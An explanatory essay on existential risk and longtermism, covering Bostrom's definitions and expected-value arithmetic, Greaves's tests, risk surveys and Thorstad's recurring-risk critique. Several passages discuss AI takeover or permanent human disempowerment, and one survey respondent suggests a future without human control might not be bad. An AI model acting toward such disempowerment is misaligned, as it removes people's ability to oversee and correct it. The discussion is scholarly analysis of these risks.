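# Existential risk and the long-run future: should avoiding extinction come before other goods?

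## What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that brings Earth-originating intelligent life to a premature end, or that permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002) and later argued that preventing these catastrophes should come before nearly every other moral aim. Researchers on nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI have since taken up the term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. How convincing Bostrom's argument seems depends a good deal on which events count as existential catastrophes.

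Much of the concern goes back to a comparison that Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is larger. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so almost all of human history may still be to come. If 1 per cent survived, about 80 million people today, they could rebuild and continue that history, but a war that killed everyone would end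 it.

Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone assumes that the survivors of the first war recover. If they and their descendants never get beyond subsistence, that war also destroys most of what Parfit feared losing through extinction. A definition of existential catastrophe limited to extinction would exclude such a war.

### Bostrom's grid and the four classes

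In the 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A terminal risk kills its victims or does irreversible damage that radically reduces their potential to live as they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and genocide or permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade would not qualify, whatever the number of dead, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

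Bostrom revised the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Its scope now extended to "pan-generational", meaning that a harm affects all or almost all future generations, and its severity ranged from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is pan-generational and crushing. He also changed the definition. In 2002, an existential risk was one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2013 definition refers to "premature extinction" instead of annihilation and specifies potential "for desirable future development".

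Each paper also divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The 2013 paper defines its classes in relation to technological maturity, Bostrom's term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. These classes correspond roughly to those of the 2002 paper, which have more colourful names.

| Class (2013) | Name in 2002 | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
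| Human extinction | Bang | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Someone releases an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed and kills nearly everyone it infects; the rest die out |
| Permanent stagnation | Crunch | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors lack the easily mined coal, oil and metals to rebuild it |
| Flawed realisation | Shriek | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that achieves only a small part of the good that was possible | A small group controls the first superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human abilities in practically every field) and imposes its own values on the world |
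| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | A race to colonise space rewards those who spend everything on further expansion, until little that people value is left |

Bostrom judged crunches much less probable than bangs, and gave shrieks a substantial probability.

An observer needs no settled view about ethics to recognise a plague that kills everyone or a collapse without recovery. But identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a judgement about which futures are worth having. Two people might disagree about whether a stable, technologically advanced theocracy is a fulfilment or a catastrophe. Bostrom conceded this point for shrieks and gave an awkward example, which he left unresolved. Suppose that a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now. Then even a smooth transition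 to an excellent world would be an existential catastrophe if it took eighty years, because nearly all of those people would be dead.

Counting extinction as a disaster also involves a value judgement, though one that is easier to overlook. Bostrom notes that this judgement presupposes being alive is not worse than never existing.

### Why extinction is the wrong test

Extinction, meaning the end of the human population with no descendants, is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) gives several cases where humanity survives but loses most of the value of its future. In one, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. In another, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. That would be a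 bad form of lock-in, a state in which certain values, institutions or holders of power become effectively permanent.

Whether extinction counts as an existential catastrophe depends on when it happens and who is left. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, and an end after billions of good years would not count. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be *Homo sapiens* or live on Earth. Greaves would add "sentient", arguing that a successor must be capable of wellbeing, or at least bring about lives that are. On this reading, AI systems that replaced our species could in principle carry on humanity's future, though whether that should console anyone is a further moral question.

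### Lost potential and lost expected value

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He uses "humanity" as broadly as Bostrom does, and does not mention extinction separately because extinction also destroys that potential. Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent and asks what "potential" could mean in them.

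Greaves uses a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" to test the obvious measure of humanity's potential, the value of the best future that remains possible. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but it has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe, but by this measure humanity has lost no potential, because the best possible future is still possible.

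Expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, gives a better answer. Suppose immediate, painless extinction is worth 0 and a flourishing future is worth 100. Suppose also that before the takeover humanity has a 60 per cent chance of the flourishing future and a 40 per cent chance of a mediocre one worth 20, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If the dictatorship is worth 5 when it lasts, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its overthrow restores the flourishing future, the takeover reduces the expected value to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. That is a loss of more than nine-tenths, even though the best possible outcome is still worth 100.

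Greaves turns this into a test. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X immediate and painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where α is some large fraction. In the example the loss is 62.05 and extinction would cost 68, so the takeover passes even with α at 0.9. Greaves suggests 0.9 but thinks 0.5 would also be reasonable, and the choice has consequences. An event that cut the expected value from 68 to 30 would be an existential catastrophe at 0.5. At 0.9 it would be a trajectory change for the worse, a lasting change in how good the future is without an existential catastrophe.

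The "if" also needs care. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. When the public finds out, its estimate of the future's value collapses, although the discovery has made nothing worse. Under ordinary conditioning, which updates probabilities as one would on hearing news, the discovery itself would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which works out what would follow if the event happened and does not raise the probability of anything the event would not cause. The takeover then counts as the catastrophe, and the discovery is only evidence of it.

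Ord also considered defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course. Greaves objects that this excludes cases people worry about, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is frightening because humanity would be far from its best course. The objection seems right, and if it is, the sensible reading of "potential" is just expected value. But a temporary harm could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, for example if a sadist created a vast number of tortured people this century and life then returned to normal. Greaves's preferred definition excludes such a case by requiring the loss to be permanent.

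### The moral views in play

All of this measures losses against extinction, so it identifies enormous losses only if extinction is itself one. On the total view, an outcome is better if it contains more wellbeing in total, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise have existed. Parfit's step from 99 to 100 per cent of people killed is then a vast loss if future lives would be good on the whole, because it prevents all of them.

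On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, usually those who exist or will exist anyway. Someone who is never born loses nothing by it. In its simplest form, the view implies that the loss in Parfit's last step is mainly the deaths of the remaining 80 million people, which is terrible but far smaller than the loss in the step before it. A person-affecting view can still give strong reasons to prevent extinction, since extinction could kill eight billion people alive now, but it does not count the lives that would never begin as a further, enormous loss. Greaves mentions other grounds for doubting that extinction would be so bad, such as giving the relief of suffering strong priority over happiness, or weighing the harm that humans do to other animals. Greaves expects that people with these doubts would still class some outcomes, such as permanent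 totalitarianism, as existential catastrophes.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism adds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today. Neither view determines whether survival should come first, because a longtermist might work to prevent extinction or to improve a future in which humanity survives. A further argument is needed for maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

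### Estimates of the risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. People tend to enter this field because they already think the danger is large, and the organisers chose whom to invite, so the figures reflect opinion inside one community.

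Estimates from self-selected groups can differ greatly from those of other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard gave, before it began, a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In a 2023 survey with a very similar question, 1,321 AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. Small differences in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap.

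The best recent estimate from a broader group concerns a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel, which *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, given rapid progress, the median is 15 per cent. Sudden extinction is only one way to cross that threshold, so its probability can be no higher. A takeover that disempowered humanity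 without killing many people would not cross it, though it would count in the summit's question.

Older estimates disagreed just as widely. In 2020, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the following century at one in six. In a 2022 tournament, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) put it at 1 per cent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a still wider split over the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, with 20 per cent among concerned experts and 0.12 per cent among sceptics, most of them superforecasters. That study counted only extinction, or a collapse that held the world economy or population at a tiny fraction of its present size for a million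 years, so it would have excluded a permanent dictatorship that was rich and populous.

The summit's question, by contrast, is broader than Bostrom's definition. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, but added that a future without human control might not be bad. Under Bostrom's definition, disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it also destroys most of the potential for a good future, so the 25 per cent may include outcomes that he would not count.

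## The expected-value argument for putting extinction first

Bostrom's case for giving existential risk priority depends on how much a catastrophe would destroy and on whether people can make one less likely, so it doesn't require any one of these risk estimates to be right. It could hold at a risk of 1 per cent as well as at 25. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* makes the case for what Bostrom calls a simplified version of one important class of moral theories. The steps are roughly as follows.

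1. A life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists.
2. Lives are usually good, and their value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the number of future lives could be vast.
4. People alive now can change the probability of such a catastrophe.
5. Anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole should do whatever has the greatest expected value.

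If all five are true, even a very small cut in the probability of catastrophe is worth more than almost any ordinary good deed. The argument covers every kind of existential catastrophe, but it fits extinction best because it assumes the loss is total.

### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom gives three estimates of how much life the future could hold.

| Who lives, and where | Main assumptions | Size of the future |
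|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 1 billion people at a time for 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans across the accessible universe | One habitable planet for every 1,000 stars, each supporting 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10³⁴ life-years |
| Emulated minds (human brains simulated on computers) | Each star powers 10⁴² operations a second for 5 billion years; one brain needs 10¹⁷ a second | 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives |

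A billion people for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ life-years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The jump to 10⁵⁴ life-years comes mostly from counting minds run on computers. Computers powered by one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over 5 billion years that makes 5 × 10³⁴ life-years, more than the whole biological estimate for the accessible universe. These life-years matter morally only if such minds would be conscious and their lives worth living. Bostrom grants that several of the astronomical inputs are debatable, but points out that an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect the conclusion.

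His first worked example uses the smallest figure. A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, so cutting the risk by that much is worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. (The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, gives ten billion for the same example, which is the answer for a cut of one millionth.)

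The second example takes the 10⁵² emulated lives, allows only a 1 per cent chance that the figure is right, and supposes a cut of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The product is

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but his own figures give an answer ten billion times larger. The error understates his case, but it is a little worrying that a mistake of that size doesn't affect his conclusion. When the stakes are this large, almost any reduction in the risk is enough to support the conclusion, and evidence about the size of the reduction hardly matters.

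The expected number of future lives is also smaller than the number the future could hold. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting the full billion years on Earth and otherwise dies out fairly soon, the expected number of lives falls from 10¹⁶ to about 10¹⁴, and the hundred million lives in the first example become one million. Bostrom can easily reply that a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the biological estimate for the accessible universe would by itself add 10²⁶ expected lives, but the argument then depends on humanity settling space.

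### Why safety outranks speed

Numbers of this size seem at first to be a reason to settle space quickly. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss of future lives from delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which it takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. If the future inhabitants were simulated minds, each century of delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or 10²⁹ a second. With biological humans only, the loss would still exceed 10¹³ lives a second. On this reckoning, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

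But a delay loses only a small part of a future that lasts billions of years, while a catastrophe loses all of it. If value builds up at a steady rate over T years, a delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total, and raising the probability of catastrophe by p reduces the expected total by a fraction p. The two losses are equal when d = pT. If p is 0.01 and T is a billion years, d is 10 million years, so Bostrom says that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

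By the same equation, a year's delay is worth accepting if it lowers the total risk by more than one in a billion. A particular delay may not lower the risk at all, however, since waiting can also prolong exposure to other dangers.

The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that people now often use the phrase for the value lost if humanity never expands into space, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost by expanding late.

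Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay applies only on the total view. If only existing people matter, he reckoned, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive, which he thought made it very important but comparable to poverty and disease. He also thought that some of those people might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. Their gains might be enormous, but they would miss them if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance speed against safety, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

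### What happens without each premise

The argument depends heavily on valuing future lives equally with present ones. Suppose instead that each year of delay takes 1 per cent off the value of a life. An endless run of equally good years is then worth about as much as 100 years at full value. With Bostrom's billion people on Earth, the value of the future falls from 10¹⁶ lives to 10⁹, and his 10⁻⁸ reduction in extinction risk is worth ten lives instead of a hundred million. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the conclusion could hold under some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 1 per cent a year, a population of 10³⁸ living 10,000 years from now would count for less than one person today.

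If the lives of people who would not otherwise exist do not count, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point protects only the eight billion people alive now, and saves about 80 lives in expectation. A project that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would still save eight million lives in expectation, which might be excellent value. But it would have to compete with vaccines and clean water on cost per life saved, because the number of possible future lives would no longer count in its favor.

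Bostrom's argument requires only that some significant part of value adds up across lives, so a view on which variety matters as well as numbers could still reach his conclusion. If all value levels off as the population grows, extinction may still be a terrible loss, but losing 10⁵² future lives would be hardly worse than losing 10¹⁶. If future lives were bad on average, the totals would be just as large but negative.

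How large the future is likely to be depends on later risk as well as on physics, because a civilisation that faces a serious danger every century will probably not last a billion years, even if someone averts the first catastrophe. In his examples, Bostrom assumes a reduction in the probability of catastrophe without saying who would achieve it or how. If nobody can tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk, its expected benefit may be zero, and a project that raises the risk slightly does enormous expected harm by the same arithmetic.

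Some people reject maximising expected value, perhaps because it lets tiny probabilities of huge payoffs dominate a decision. They can dismiss the 10⁻²⁰ example and still care a great deal about reducing extinction risk by one percentage point.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

When Bostrom first stated maxipok in 2002, he called any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe "okay". He offered the rule to people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole, and called it at best a rule of thumb, since there are clearly other moral aims. He meant it to direct limited altruism away from projects that mostly make the giver feel good. The 2013 paper keeps these limits and adds that infinite values and extremely small chances raise unresolved problems.

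The Future of Humanity Institute is more cautious still. It says it may be correct both to reduce existential risk and to help those in need today. It calls reducing existential risk a dominant priority only under certain moral assumptions, and only when done by "deontologically permissible methods", meaning methods that break no moral prohibition.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. No action removes existential risk completely. In Bostrom's example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could destroy the Earth at any moment. Since extinction is a possible outcome of every action, following maximin means doing whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen, and Bostrom remarks that everyone should then start partying. Maxipok is instead based on the probability of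 catastrophe, which people can sometimes change.

Maxipok also differs from maximising expected value because it ignores differences among the futures that avoid catastrophe. That is harmless if those futures are about equally good, or if nobody can influence which of them comes about. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok because they doubt both conditions.

### Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism

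Bostrom's examples leave out what a cut in risk would cost. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, try to account for that cost. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. These decisions include which career to choose and how a society or a donor should spend money that could go to any cause. The far future begins about a century from now.

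For comparison, they use insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Their three estimates of the expected number of future beings are a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate is for a future in which humanity has a million years on Earth, with no digital minds and no settlement of space. The table shows the expected number of lives that each $100 saves or makes possible.

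| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future beings | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The estimate in the AI row is based on the assumptions that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 10⁻⁵ per $1 billion, or 10⁻¹² per $100.

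On the restricted figure, bed nets are about 800 times as cost-effective as asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic spending. AI work is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness. A reader who doubts that humanity will settle space or create digital minds therefore has to rely on the AI estimate, the one least supported by measurement, to justify putting extinction first.

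Greaves and MacAskill reply that the AI estimate would have to be wildly wrong to change the ranking. Bed nets would come out ahead on the restricted figure if, say, the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of it, a combination they consider unreasonable. They are probably right that the chance is higher than that, since even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put it at 0.12 per cent. It is much harder to judge how far $1 billion would reduce it.

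The calculations assume total utilitarianism, but the argument also works under weaker assumptions. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, starts from an enormous expected population and the moral claim that all the consequences of an action matter, whenever they happen. Greaves and MacAskill also test the argument by relaxing particular assumptions. Aversion to risk seems to strengthen it, because most of the work it recommends consists of preventing catastrophes. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off seems to have much the same effect. A zero discount rate on future wellbeing is the one feature of utilitarianism they call near-essential.

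Population ethics poses a harder problem for the argument. They concede that preventing extinction may beat the best near-term projects only on controversial views such as the total view. This is why the AI example matters so much to them. If an AI system, or a dictator equipped with one, took permanent control, the population might still be huge, and the concern would be how well those people lived. People who see no loss in others never existing can still care about that, as can people who expect the future to be bad on average.

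The move broadens support for strong longtermism, but not for putting extinction first. Someone persuaded only by the AI example has a reason to care how humanity's future goes, but no new reason to prevent extinction.

### Three claims about priority

Bostrom's calculation supports three easily confused claims to very different degrees: that extinction would be very bad, that reducing its risk is the best use of extra effort, and that reducing this risk should override other duties.

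If future lives count equally, add up and would be mostly good, then the calculation establishes that extinction would be very bad, whether or not anybody can prevent it. Even the estimated number of future lives on Earth alone is more than a million times the present population.

To show that reducing the risk is the best use of extra effort, we must also know how much the effort would reduce it and what else the effort could achieve. Bostrom's multiplication gives the value of a reduction only once we know its size. Bostrom also thinks that saving a billion lives would raise or lower existential risk, and that this effect would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. If he is right, counting only the deaths that bed nets prevent understates what is at stake in buying them. Greaves and MacAskill leave out such indirect effects, though they think it unlikely that bed nets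 happen to be the best way to help the far future.

The case for putting more effort into preventing extinction depends on how much is already spent on it. Preventing extinction may be a priority for the next billion dollars without being a priority at every level of spending. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it, and they were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) describes the standard argument as covering only a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

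The calculation compares outcomes and leaves out promises, rights and what parents owe their children, so it does not establish the claim about overriding duties. Greaves and MacAskill argue separately that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious prohibition is involved. Critics can answer that tiny benefits to each of a great many people do not add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, who might be obliged to go even though his service would barely change any other individual's prospects. They admit that this case does not involve giving up the chance to save many identified people.

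Their argument deliberately leaves serious prohibitions in place, and they deny that it could justify atrocities. Bostrom went further in 2002, but only for an extreme case. He imagined a manufacturing technology so versatile that, if it spread unregulated, some hate group or lone psychopath would eventually use it to build self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere. If one country refused to regulate the technology and all persuasion failed, he argued, the need to save humankind would override the normal prohibition on violating national sovereignty, though the intervention should use no more force than necessary. Much of that justification comes from the high probability of disaster if nobody acts, so it doesn't support attacking a country to lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

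## What happens to the argument when risk recurs

In Bostrom's examples, reducing the probability of catastrophe raises the chance of having the whole future, as if humanity had to survive only once. But people who get through this century will face other dangers in the next one. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century, and cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. A steady risk of 1 per cent per century gives a cumulative risk of 63 per cent over a hundred centuries and more than 99.99 per cent over a thousand.

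David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* that recurring risk weakens the case for prioritizing existential risk, and weakens it most for people who think the risk is high. He accepts expected-value reasoning and the total view for the sake of argument. For simplicity, he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

### The same risk every century

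Thorstad starts from a model of Toby Ord's. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value afterwards. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four centuries like this one if the extinction risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

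Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival secures this century, worth v, and everything expected after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The action is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

In this model, the value of halving the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains are worth 0.5v, the value of half a century. Halving a higher risk removes more danger, but the future it protects is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

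Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than v. That is still enormous by ordinary standards. If ten billion people live in a century, a 10 per cent cut in the risk is worth a billion lives. But cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth only a hundredth of a life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than a reduction that small, although Bostrom's argument was supposed to work for tiny reductions too.

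### Growth and longer-lasting cuts

Thorstad then changes the assumptions one at a time to see whether any change rescues the argument. Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. This comparison weakens the pessimist's case further. An absolute cut of a in the probability is worth av/r, so removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent and only 0.005v when it is 20 per cent.

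Future centuries may also be better or more populous than this one. If the nth century is worth n times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If it is worth n² times as much, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The table gives the value of a 10 per cent relative cut. It includes a column for cubic growth, which might occur if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed.

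| Risk per century | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | 75 million v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth in the value of each century strengthens the argument, but far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. But if growth is exponential and outpaces the risk, the expected value of the future becomes infinite. At 20 per cent risk per century, value need only grow by 25 per cent a century, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Thorstad thinks nobody should expect such growth to last forever. If income per head, now about $12,000, kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He is surely right, though a burst of growth that later levels off is more plausible.

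An action might also reduce risk for longer than a century. Removing all risk for the next N centuries adds only Nv. Cutting risk by a fraction f in every future century adds f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, a 10 per cent cut adds five-ninths of the value of a century, and a 90 per cent cut adds the value of 45 centuries. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

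### The time of perils

The argument still holds if the risk itself falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that some of them learn to limit it and survive this "time of perils". The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period.

Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and s in every century after that. Once the peril is over, the future is worth V = v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

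fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V.

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the perilous period and cannot exceed fv. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. The action adds fr to the chance of surviving this century, but humanity must still get through the other N − 1 perilous centuries before it can enjoy V.

If the risk per century is 20 per cent during the peril and 0.01 per cent afterwards, V is 9,999v. If the peril lasts one century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth 0.02v + 0.02 × 9,999v, or 200v. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth about 0.1v + 0.02 × 0.8¹⁹ × 9,999v. Since 0.8¹⁹, the chance of surviving the other nineteen centuries, is about 0.0144, the total is about 3v.

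| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

The argument therefore holds only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and has a long and happy life to look forward to afterwards, so they should spend heavily on safety. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

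If the peril lasts one century, the commonsense view that higher risk makes prevention more valuable holds again. If the peril lasts longer, for N centuries, cutting the risk by a given fraction raises the chance of reaching safety most when the risk per century is 1/N. For a five-century peril, a higher estimate of risk therefore strengthens the case for prevention up to 20 per cent per century and weakens it beyond that.

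### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to published estimates. He argues that they wrongly use cumulative risk instead of period risk, and that they leave out background risk and population change.

Thorstad illustrates the error about cumulative risk with Bostrom's claim that cutting extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives. The claim holds only if the cut adds 10⁻⁸ to the chance that humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million (10⁷) centuries. For that chance to be even 10⁻⁸, the risk per century, r, can be at most about 1.8 in a million, the solution to (1 − r)^(10⁷) = 10⁻⁸. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but the slip doesn't affect his point.) Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad concludes that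 Bostrom's reduction looks tiny but is huge, and that it depends on distant centuries that nobody alive today can control.

In comments on *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, posted on the EA Forum, Ord accepts the arithmetic but rejects this conclusion. He argues that there only has to be some chance that risk later falls, whether or not the person reducing risk today causes that fall. Ord notes that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so risks near one in a billion per year occur in nature, and he thinks a one-in-a-million chance that humanity reaches that level would be enough for Bostrom's argument.

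Ord is right about what the action itself must achieve, but a one-in-a-million chance would reduce Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives to about a hundred. Ord's defence therefore depends on the chance being much higher than that, as he estimates it is.

Background risk is the risk from everything other than the danger someone is trying to reduce. Thorstad's example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction event by 1 per cent. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, a total of 10¹⁶ life-years, and used three methods to estimate the biological risk per century.

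Thorstad adds a constant total risk r per century, which includes the biological risk b. Each century that humanity survives contains 10¹² life-years. Cutting b by 1 per cent of its value in every century adds 10¹² × 0.01b/[r(r − 0.01b)] life-years, and making the same cut in this century alone adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r. If b is 2 per cent and r is 20 per cent, the one-century cut adds a billion life-years at $250 each. The table shows the cost per life-year for all three estimates.

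| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, cut lasts forever | Total risk 20%, cut this century only | Total risk 1%, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
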